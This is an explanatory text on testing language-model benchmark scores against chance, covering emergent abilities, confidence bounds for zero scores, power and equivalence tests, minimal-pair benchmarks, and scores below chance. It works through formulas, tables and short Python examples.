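Most comparisons with chance aim to show that a model has an ability, but a score at chance can also serve as evidence that it lacks one. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In their graphs, the score on a task stays close to random until models reach a certain size, then climbs well above random.

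"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" uses arithmetic as one of its main examples. On a mix of three-digit additions and subtractions and two-digit multiplications, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that are used to measure its size. Only the largest version, with 175 billion, could add four- or five-digit numbers. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average. If abilities really appear this way, developers can't tell from small models what larger ones will be able to do, including anything dangerous.

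The same survey describes a case in which researchers drew too strong a conclusion from a chance-level score. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, about three times the size of GPT-3, later scored above chance without the design changes they had proposed.

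### More questions for the small models

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the small models had some ability but the tests were too short to detect it. On a test with *n* questions, the lowest score above zero is 1/*n*, so a 100-question test can't produce a score of 0.5%. They tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers. When they generated extra questions, all four models scored above chance on both tasks.

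The chance baseline for adding two four-digit numbers is very low. If every four-digit number is equally likely, always guessing the most common sum, 10,999, is right one time in 9,000. One right answer out of 100 then has a p-value of 0.011, which is enough to move a score from 0%, which looks like no ability, to significantly above chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" separately argues that the choice of metric can make improvement look sudden. An exact match requires every digit to be right, so steady progress on single digits produces a steep rise in accuracy, while a score that counts wrong digits improves smoothly. The paper also argues that BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some would show a jump by chance. It puts the number at about a million, although its own figures (220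 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000.

The results on the extra questions are evidence against calling the ability absent, but they are weaker evidence on whether it appears suddenly. None of the four models has between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so they skip the 13 billion size at which Wei and colleagues reported the jump. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that the curves look smooth partly because of a logarithmic axis. On the longer answers, accuracy still rises from below 10% in the smaller models to nearly 100% in the largest. They also note that Schaeffer and colleagues gave no error bounds or statistical tests for the match between their data and their mathematical model.

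Later studies have not settled the matter. According to the survey by Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. Gu and colleagues (2025) did find sharp transitions in how models learn facts, even with a smooth metric. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained at least 200 small models at each size, differing only in their random starting points. Near the critical size, some runs failed and others succeeded, with few in between, and the share that succeeded grew smoothly with size. A graph with one model per size could therefore look sudden or gradual by chance, and extra test questions wouldn't reveal this. An October 2026 chapter in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness as contested.

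### Zero right out of 100

Suppose a model gets none of 100 additions right. If its true accuracy is *p*, the probability of 100 wrong answers is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295

The true accuracy could therefore be almost 3%. A shortcut is to take natural logarithms of both sides of the equation, which gives 100 × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/100, or 3/*n* for *n* questions.

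*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations with no complications, as long as *n* is above 30. With 20 questions, the rule gives 15%, while the exact figure is 13.9%.

An accuracy below 3% can be far above chance. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time, independently, gets a four-digit answer right 0.8% of the time, about 70 times as often as always guessing 10,999 would. This model would still score zero on a 100-question test 44% of the time, but almost never on a 1,000-question test.

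*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the same arithmetic to safety testing, where developers hope for zero harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent prompts without one. AdvBench, a public set of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, has 520, enough to rule out a rate of 1% if none of them produces one. But a model with a rate of 0.1% would get through all 520 about 59% of the time.

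A clean result on AdvBench is 14 times as likely if the rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it hardly helps to distinguish the two lower rates.

### How often a test detects a real advantage

On a multiple-choice benchmark, a significance test can miss a model's real advantage over random guessing. Power is the probability that the test detects a real advantage of a given size. On a 100-question subject with four options, a model needs 33 correct answers to pass the exact binomial test at 0.05, or 40 with the Bonferroni threshold for 57 subjects. The table shows how often a model reaches these scores.

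| True accuracy | Gets 33 or more right | Gets 40 or more right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29% | 2% |
| 35% | 70% | 17% |
| 40% | 94% | 54% |
| 45% | 99% | 87% |
| 50% | over 99% | 98% |

Two lines of Python give any entry:

```
from scipy.stats import binom
print(binom.sf(32, 100, 0.35))   # 33 or more right: 0.70
```

A model with a true accuracy of 35% in all 57 subjects would score above the Bonferroni threshold in about ten of them on average. A reader might wrongly conclude that it knows those ten subjects and guesses in the other 47.

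*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes the same pattern in medicine. Only five of 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack had found a significant effect, but the combined results of all 24 showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland blame the non-significant trials for a long delay before doctors appreciated the treatment. In another trial, which compared two treatments for bleeding veins, researchers enrolled 100 patients although they had calculated that they needed 1,800. This left them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they were looking for, yet they concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

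A tester can calculate the required number of questions in advance. Scores have to clear a threshold 1.645 standard errors above the baseline. For 80% power, the true accuracy has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, because 80% of a normal curve lies above that point. Setting the sum of the two distances equal to the advantage and solving for *n* gives a formula that appears in SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, a manual for statistical software:

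*n* = ( (0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 1.645 × √(*c*(1 − *c*))) / (*p* − *c*) )²

where *c* is the baseline and *p* is the true accuracy. For 30% against 25%, the top of the fraction is 0.386 + 0.712 = 1.098. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 480 questions. For the Bonferroni threshold, 3.13 replaces 1.645.

| True accuracy (baseline 25%) | Questions for one test | Questions with Bonferroni for 57 tests |
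|---|---|---|
| 26% | 11,700 | 29,700 |
| 27% | 2,950 | 7,470 |
| 30% | 480 | 1,210 |
| 35% | 125 | 310 |
| 40% | 57 | 140 |

An MMLU subject of average size, with 247 questions, detects a true accuracy of 30% only about half the time, even without a correction.

### Showing that a model is close to chance

A model can therefore get a non-significant result because it is guessing or because the test is too short. Researchers often treat such a result as proof of guessing. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, almost all of which relied on a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, still call treating non-significance as proof of no effect one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

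With enough data, a tester can show that a model's accuracy is within a stated margin of 25%, such as 5 points, but not that it is exactly 25%. The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one with the null hypothesis that the true accuracy is 30% or more and the other with the null hypothesis that it is 20% or less. If the tester rejects both at the 0.05 level, they can conclude that the accuracy lies between 20% and 30%. Running two tests requires no correction, because at most one of the null hypotheses can be true.

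The same test can be done by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 20% and 30%. If it does, the model is equivalent to chance within the margin. The level is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests leaves 5% in its own tail.

On a 100-question subject, rejecting a true accuracy of 30% takes at most 22 right answers, and rejecting 20% takes at least 28, so no score can reject both. Even exactly 25 right answers are not enough to show that a model's accuracy is within 5 points of chance.

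The required number of questions, from Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion*, an online calculator, is

*n* = *c*(1 − *c*) × ( (1.645 + 1.28) / margin )²

for a model that is truly at chance. The 1.28 replaces the 0.84 because a guesser can now fail in two directions, by scoring too high or too low. For 80% power, each direction can take up only 10%. With a baseline of 25% and a margin of 5 points, this gives about 640 questions. If a guesser gets 161 of 643 right, both p-values from this code are below 0.01:

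```
from scipy.stats import binomtest
binomtest(161, 643, 0.30, alternative="less").pvalue
binomtest(161, 643, 0.20, alternative="greater").pvalue
```

A tester who only wants to show that a model is no more than 5 points above chance can drop the second test and needs only about 500 questions.

A score can also pass both a test for being above chance and a test for being close to it. The smallest GPT-3 scored 25.9% on MMLU, which is significantly above chance, but its 90% interval of about 25.3% to 26.5% is within 2 points of chance. The next size up scored 24.9%, with an interval of 24.3% to 25.5%, which is within 1 point. The claim that small models score close to random is therefore well supported for MMLU. The short arithmetic tests could not support the same claim, because an accuracy of 1% or 2% on them is far above chance.

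### How wide the margin should be

Tomek and colleagues say authors should set the margin at the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and should state and justify it. One way to judge a margin around chance is to convert it to adjusted accuracy. A true accuracy of 30% on four-option questions could mean a model knows about 7% of the answers and guesses the rest, and 35% could mean it knows about 13%. A tester might ignore 7% in a general knowledge test but not in a test of dangerous knowledge.

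| Margin around 25% | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 160 |
| 5 points | 640 |
| 3 points | 1,780 |
| 2 points | 4,010 |
| 1 point | 16,060 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, which gives testers a reason to choose a wide one. When nothing else determines the margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. On a 100-question subject, that would be about 13 points either way, so a model with a true accuracy of 37% would count as equivalent to a guesser. A tester in that position does better to call the result inconclusive.

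Some recent evaluations justify their margins. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares eight top-scoring models using a margin of 5 points, because the gap between them and the next group was 30 to 48 points. It repeats the test at 3 and 7 points to show how much the result depends on the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, uses 10 points, the tolerance it had already set for its difficulty levels. Twelve models were equivalent in the two languages by that standard, although four of them showed significant differences of up to 4.8 points. A 10-point margin may suit a comparison of languages but would be very loose around a 25% baseline.

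Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model, which uses less memory, performs as well as the original. None stated an equivalence margin in advance. The sample sizes in Singh's tables are too small, because the formula uses 0.84 where an equivalence test, which can fail in two ways, needs 1.28. For one comparison at a 2-point margin, the listed 2,730 questions give about 60% power instead of the stated 80%. Reaching 80% would take about 3,780 questions.

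### Two models on a data structures exam

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* describes two models, Mathstral (21.94%) and LLaMA (31.01%), as "not significantly above" chance, which was 28%. It reports no test or margin.

The study drew 200 questions at random and asked each one ten times, five with a plain prompt and five with a prompt to reason step by step. The published percentages are consistent with 170 multiple-choice questions, or 1,700 answers per model. Whether a score differs significantly from chance depends on how similar the ten answers to each question are, and the table shows the two extremes.

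| | Ten answers count as one (170) | All answers independent (1,700) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, p-value against 28% | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| LLaMA, 90% interval | 25.5% to 37.1% | 29.2% to 32.9% |
| Mathstral, 90% interval | 17.2% to 27.6% | 20.3% to 23.6% |

By the design effect formula, LLaMA's score stops being significant once the correlation between answers to the same question exceeds about 0.2. Models' answers are usually more correlated than that, so "not significantly above" is probably right. This doesn't show that LLaMA was guessing. In the first column, its interval includes both 28% and 37%, and a test on 170 independent answers would detect a true accuracy of 33% only about 40% of the time. The data are equally consistent with guessing and with a modest knowledge of data structures. In the second column, LLaMA would be above chance but within 5 points of it. The paper's introduction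 gives a different score for LLaMA, 27.851%, which would put it almost exactly on the baseline.

The result for Mathstral is clearer because its interval ends below 28% in both columns. The data therefore rule out any advantage over the baseline, a stronger conclusion than the paper's. However, the study counted only exact matches as correct, so Mathstral may have lost points for replies in the wrong form.

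Showing that LLaMA's accuracy is within 5 percentage points of 28% would take about 690 independent questions, and detecting a true accuracy of 33% with 80% power would take about 515. The full exam collection has 319 multiple-choice questions, which is too few for either purpose if the model answers each question once.

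## Pairs of sentences: scores below chance, and above chance for the wrong reason

A minimal-pair test evaluates a language model without asking it a question. It compares the probabilities the model gives to two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the product of these is the probability of the sentence. The model gets the item right if the better sentence has the higher probability, so the random baseline is 50%.

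The two sentences have to be nearly identical because longer sentences and sentences with rarer words also get lower probabilities. Minimal pairs suit small models, which can't follow instructions. Every pair produces an answer, so missing or unreadable replies can't cause a low score.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that some linguists doubt that comparing paired sentences measures grammatical knowledge, since people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative. Others reply that a sentence's probability depends mostly on its meaning, and that comparing two sentences with the same meaning removes much of meaning's influence.

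### BLiMP and the BabyLM challenge

The best-known collection of minimal pairs is BLiMP (the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs), which has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs covering 12 kinds of grammatical rule. On one set, a guesser gets 500 pairs right on average, and a score of 527 is significantly above chance at the 0.05 level. With Bonferroni's correction for all 67 sets, the threshold rises to 551.

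BLiMP is a main test in the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. One track allows up to 10 million words and another up to 100 million. Bazin and colleagues put the best BLiMP scores in these tracks at 81% and 86%, compared with about 90% for individual people.

Averages this high can hide sub-tasks at chance. GPT-2, an older design that the organizers use as a baseline, scored 65% on a set of harder grammatical pairs after training on 10 million words, but was barely above chance on the pairs about forming questions. Training on more words did not help. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge, stayed within a few points of 50%.

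Scores this close to 50% depend on how the software treats ties. If it counts a pair as correct when both sentences get the same score, a guesser scores 50% plus half the share of ties, or 55% when one pair in ten is tied. The simplest remedy is to leave out tied pairs and apply the binomial test to the rest.

### Two explanations for a score of 50%

HYPERNYM, one of the extra sub-tasks the organizers wrote, tests whether a model knows that one category contains another. *GPT or BERT* (2024) gives the example that a dog is a mammal, so having a dog means having a mammal. In the second edition, models scored between 47.1% and 55.0% on its 842 pairs. The top score has an uncorrected one-sided p-value of about 0.002, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 20 models, but five points above chance is a small advantage.

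Training on few words doesn't fully explain the result. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on the first edition, found that even the larger models included for comparison scored very close to chance. It suggests that the models may be choosing almost at random, or that they may have systematic biases that cancel out because the test is counterbalanced, with each superficial feature pointing to the right answer as often as to the wrong one.

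Suppose a model always prefers the sentence with the more common word, and the correct sentence has that word in half the pairs. The model scores 50%, as a random guesser would on average, although none of its choices are random. Splitting the pairs by whether the correct sentence has the more common word reveals the difference. The biased model would get every pair right in one half and every pair wrong in the other, whereas a guesser would score about 50% in both.

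The models in *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models* (2023) scored near chance on BLiMP overall, but exactly 0% or 100% on some of the smaller sets.

### Two null hypotheses

On a test like this, "the model does no better than chance" can therefore mean either that the model guesses independently on each pair or that its average accuracy over kinds of pair is 50%.

Suppose a test has ten templates with 100 pairs each, and a model gets every pair right in six templates and every pair wrong in the other four. Its score is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%.

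| | Item-level test | Template-level test |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The model guesses independently on each pair | A template is as likely to go against the model as for it |
| Count | 600 of 1,000 pairs | 6 of 10 templates |
| p-value | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.38 |
| Claim it could support | The model is not a random guesser | The model would beat 50% on new templates of this kind |

Both p-values are one-sided and correct. The item-level test rejects guessing, since a guesser would almost never get 600 of the 1,000 pairs right. But this doesn't show that the model knows the rule being tested. A model with a fixed preference unrelated to the rule, like the earlier one for technical-sounding options, would get six or more of the ten templates right about 38% of the time. In the terms used for GSM-Symbolic, the design effect is 100, so the 1,000 pairs carry as much information as ten independent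 pairs.

The model chooses the better sentence 60% of the time on these ten templates, which supports a claim about these templates alone. Most authors want to make a broader claim, for example that a model has learned a rule of English, and for that they need the template-level test. To pass it at the 0.05 level, a model would need to score above 50% on at least nine of the ten templates, because eight gives p = 0.055. With BLiMP's 67 sets, it would need to score above 50% on at least 41.

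A model rarely gets all of a template's pairs right or all of them wrong. A sign-flip test accounts for this by using the actual scores. It subtracts 50% from each template's score, flips the signs of these differences in every possible combination, and counts how often their total is at least as high as the observed total. The test assumes that, under the null hypothesis, a template is equally likely to score a given distance above or below 50%.

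```
import numpy as np
from itertools import product
scores = np.array([1]*6 + [0]*4)          # accuracy on each template
dev = scores - 0.5
flips = np.array(list(product([1, -1], repeat=len(dev))))
print((flips @ dev >= dev.sum() - 1e-9).mean())   # 0.377
```

The item-level test on the total can also miss a model that is not guessing. If the same model got every pair right in five templates and every pair wrong in the other five, it would score exactly 50%, and the p-value would be 0.51. To detect this, the tester has to look at the spread between templates. A guesser's score on 100 pairs has a standard deviation of 5 points, so templates at 0% and 100% are each ten standard deviations from 50%. The chi-squared statistic, the sum of the squares of these distances, is 1,000, while a guesser would average 10. The templates must come from the design of the test, because groups formed after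 looking at the results will always differ.

### Plausible and implausible events

Minimal pairs can also test knowledge of the world. In *Event knowledge in large language models* (2023), Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues swapped the two nouns in sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop". Both versions contain the same words, so a model can't choose correctly just by preferring common ones. In 128 pairs, the swap usually made the event impossible, as when a laptop buys a teacher. In another 129, it made the event unlikely, as when a boy tutors a nanny.

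They tested five language models and four simpler programs, most of them based on how often words occur together. They compared each accuracy with 0.5 in a binomial test and applied a false discovery rate correction for the number of models in each group. The table shows some of the results, along with people's average plausibility ratings scored the same way.

| System | Impossible events | Unlikely events |
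|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 95% |
| MPT | 97% | 84% |
| GPT-J | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 74% |
| Structured Distributional Model (simpler program) | 90% | 49% |
| Thematic fit (simpler program) | 73% | 62% |
| Syntax-PPMI (simpler program) | 66% | 56% |

All five language models beat chance on both kinds of pair. Of the simpler programs, only thematic fit, which measures how well a noun suits its role in the sentence, beat chance on the unlikely events. It got 80 out of 129 right (62%), with a two-sided p-value of 0.008. This is below 0.0125, the Benjamini-Hochberg limit for the smallest of four p-values, so the result is significant.

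That result is fragile because many items have a partner with the same meaning. For example, "The instructor purchased the computer" is the partner of the sentence about the teacher and the laptop. About 82 of the 129 unlikely events have such a partner. If a program always got both partners right or both wrong, the 129 pairs would count as only about 88 independent pairs, and thematic fit's p-value would rise to about 0.025, above the significance threshold. GPT-2's 74% would still be far above chance.

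The data don't establish Kauf and colleagues' claim that the other three programs perform at chance on the unlikely events. Syntax-PPMI got about 72 of the 129 right, and its Wilson interval runs from 47% to 64%.

The simpler programs are also a stricter baseline than 50%. On the impossible events, the Structured Distributional Model got 115 of the 128 pairs right and GPT-J got 119. Even if GPT-J got all 115 of those pairs right plus four more, the exact p-value for the difference would be 1/16, or 0.0625. So on these pairs GPT-J is significantly better than chance, but not significantly better than a program that tracks which words go together. On the unlikely events GPT-J leads by 26 points, which is better evidence that it takes into account who did what to whom.

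### When related words point the wrong way

In the sentences about impossible events, the right answer is also the typical event. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated the two, and also varied whether the last word was related to the rest of the sentence. Each set of English sentences has five endings. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the..." can end in:

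- "doctor", which is possible, typical and related
- "patient", which is possible but atypical, and related
- "guest", which is possible but atypical, and unrelated
- "medication", which is impossible but related
- "stamp", which is impossible and unrelated

A model gets a pair right if it gives the possible sentence the higher probability. The table compares the published scores of 40 language models with those of an imaginary system that picks the related word, or picks at random when both or neither are related.

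| Right answer and wrong answer | Relatedness alone | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| "doctor" and "stamp" | 100% | 95.5% to 100% |
| "doctor" and "medication" | 50% | 85.8% to 98.1% |
| "patient" and "stamp" | 100% | 87.1% to 98.7% |
| "patient" and "medication" | 50% | 69.0% to 79.4% |
| "guest" and "stamp" | 50% | 68.4% to 84.5% |
| "guest" and "medication" | 0% | 16.8% to 42.6% |

Every model in the last row scored below 50%. The paper gives the number of English pairs as 154, but its scores match fractions of 155. With 155 pairs, a score of 64 or fewer correct (41.3%) is significantly below 50% in a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, and 38 of the 40 models scored that low. The other two, both versions of BLOOM, scored 41.9% and 42.6%, which is consistent with guessing. The 40 results are far from independent, because every model was tested on the same sentences. In Mandarin,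 with about 58 pairs, 25 models scored between 22.4% and 50.0%.

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that models' ability to tell possible events from impossible ones is far from robust. The table supports this, but it also shows that the models don't rely only on relatedness, since every model scored well above 50% when neither word was related ("guest" and "stamp").

The average of the last four rows is a fairer summary. Relatedness favors the right answer in one of these rows and the wrong answer in another, so a model that relied on relatedness alone would average 50%. Llama 3.1 8B averages 71.8% on these rows, and Gemma 2 9B, which had the lowest score on "guest" and "medication", averages 65.5%.

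Part of that advantage may come from word frequency, since the words differ from pair to pair. In a regression on the English results, models did better when the possible word was common and worse when the impossible word was common. Both effects were statistically stronger than those of relatedness. The study covers only one kind of impossibility, in which an object does something that only a living being can do. It also includes only base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants.

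### What a score below chance shows

A guesser's score falls below 50% half the time, so a low score needs a test as much as a high one does. If the score is significantly below 50%, the model systematically favors the wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B got 26 of the 155 "guest" and "medication" pairs right, and a guesser would do that badly with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷.

A model that scores 17% on a test with two options is responding to the items as strongly as one that scores 83%, since reversing all its choices would raise its score to 83%. But it is responding to something other than the rule being tested, and related words are a likely cause here. A score near zero can also come from a mistake in the scoring program. Some software reports a loss, which is lower for more probable sentences, so a program that picks the sentence with the higher loss reverses every answer. A tester can rule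 this out by checking a few easy pairs by hand.

The BabyLM challenge includes a sub-task of "tricky" question-and-answer pairs, designed to mislead models with a wrong answer that fits the nearby words. After "Who ate?", for instance, "pizza" goes naturally with "ate", but only a person's name answers the question. In the first edition, only the best models in the 100-million-word track scored above chance on these pairs. In the second edition, some models scored below 50%.

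A one-sided test for beating chance can't detect a score below chance. Gemma's 26 right answers out of 155 give it a p-value of practically 1, and reporting only that the model was "not significantly above chance" would leave out the main finding. A two-sided test is the right choice when a preference for the wrong answer would matter, which includes any benchmark with tempting wrong answers and any study of whether a model is biased in either direction. It is only slightly stricter, requiring 91 right answers out of 155 for a score significantly above chance, compared with 89 for a one-sided test.

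Treating 50% as the lowest possible result can also be misleading. *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models* points out that models often apply a rule based on word order where English uses one based on sentence structure, which can bring accuracy close to 0%. A model that improves from near 0% to 50% has lost a wrong preference, but a test against chance would show no significant difference.

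### Checking the baseline with an untrained model

One might expect a model that has learned nothing to score 50% on minimal pairs. Michaelov and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training, including one from before it began. The table gives the range of scores for ten untrained models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and the results for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

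| Pair | Ten untrained models | Pythia 6.9B, untrained | Pythia 6.9B, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" and "stamp" | 36.8% to 44.5% | 41.9% | 99.4% |
| "guest" and "medication" | 42.6% to 50.3% | 46.5% | 28.4% |

All ten untrained models scored below 45% on "doctor" and "stamp". The lowest score, 57 right out of 155, has a two-sided p-value of about 0.001 against 50%. Untrained models have learned nothing about doctors or stamps, so something else in the sentences must favor the wrong answer. Word length is a likely cause. Models split rare or long words into several pieces, and an untrained model gives every piece a similar, very low probability, so the word with more pieces almost always gets the lower probability.

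An untrained model therefore gives a more realistic baseline than a coin flip, and running one takes very little compute. The correction here is small compared with the effects of training. Pythia's score on "guest" and "medication" falls to 28.4%, well below the untrained range, so Pythia learned the preference for related words from its training text.

### Above chance without seeing the question

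A model can also beat chance on a multiple-choice test by using clues in the answer options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (*Artifacts or Abduction*, 2024) gave four language models the options from three multiple-choice datasets without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. Neither memorized test questions nor the models' ability to sometimes work out a plausible question from the options fully explained this.

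*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier case of the same problem, in tests that ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence was right on about 67% of one dataset and 53% of another, while guessing among the three labels would be right about a third of the time on either. The people who wrote the second sentences had left clues to the label. For example, they often used a negative word such as "nobody" when writing a contradiction.

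More recent benchmarks have the same weakness. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that models can often pick the correct answers on popular multiple-choice benchmarks without seeing the questions. They propose having models write their own answers, which a second model compares with the correct ones.

The random baseline can't reveal this because it ignores the item entirely, as do baselines that always give the most common label or always pick the same position. A partial-input baseline is the score of a system that sees only part of each item, which should not be enough to answer. For multiple choice, that part is usually the options. For minimal pairs, it can be the one word that differs, so the system can use how common the word is but not whether it fits the sentence.

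A tester can get such a baseline in two ways. Giving the same model the partial items shows how well that model can use the clues. Training a classifier on some partial items and scoring it on others shows how many clues the test contains, whether or not the model uses them. A trained classifier usually gives the higher and safer baseline, but it needs many items for training.

The partial-input score is an estimate from the same items, so it can't just replace 25% in the binomial test. A paired comparison avoids this problem. For example, a model could answer 200 four-option questions twice, once seeing the full question and once seeing only the options.

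| | Right with options only | Wrong with options only |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the full question | 64 | 36 |
| Wrong with the full question | 20 | 80 |

The model gets 100 right (50%) with the full question and 84 (42%) with the options alone, both far above 25%. The 64 questions it gets right both ways and the 80 it gets wrong both ways don't help to separate the two conditions. Of the remaining 56, it gets 36 right only with the full question. If seeing the question made no difference, the model would be equally likely to get each of the 56 right in either condition, and the probability of 36 or more would be 0.022. The question does help, but the evidence is much weaker than a comparison with 25% would suggest, and the gain is 8 points instead of 25.

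This comparison can also be too harsh. A model that answers correctly from the options alone may have used real knowledge, for example by recognizing that only one of four statements about chemistry is true. A model may also ignore clues in the options when it can see the question. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tested this with 820 questions, arranged so that the same options appear with different questions and different right answers. A system that sees only the options has to give the same answer each time, so it can't do better than chance. The 12 models tested showed no sign of relying on the options alone when they also had the question.
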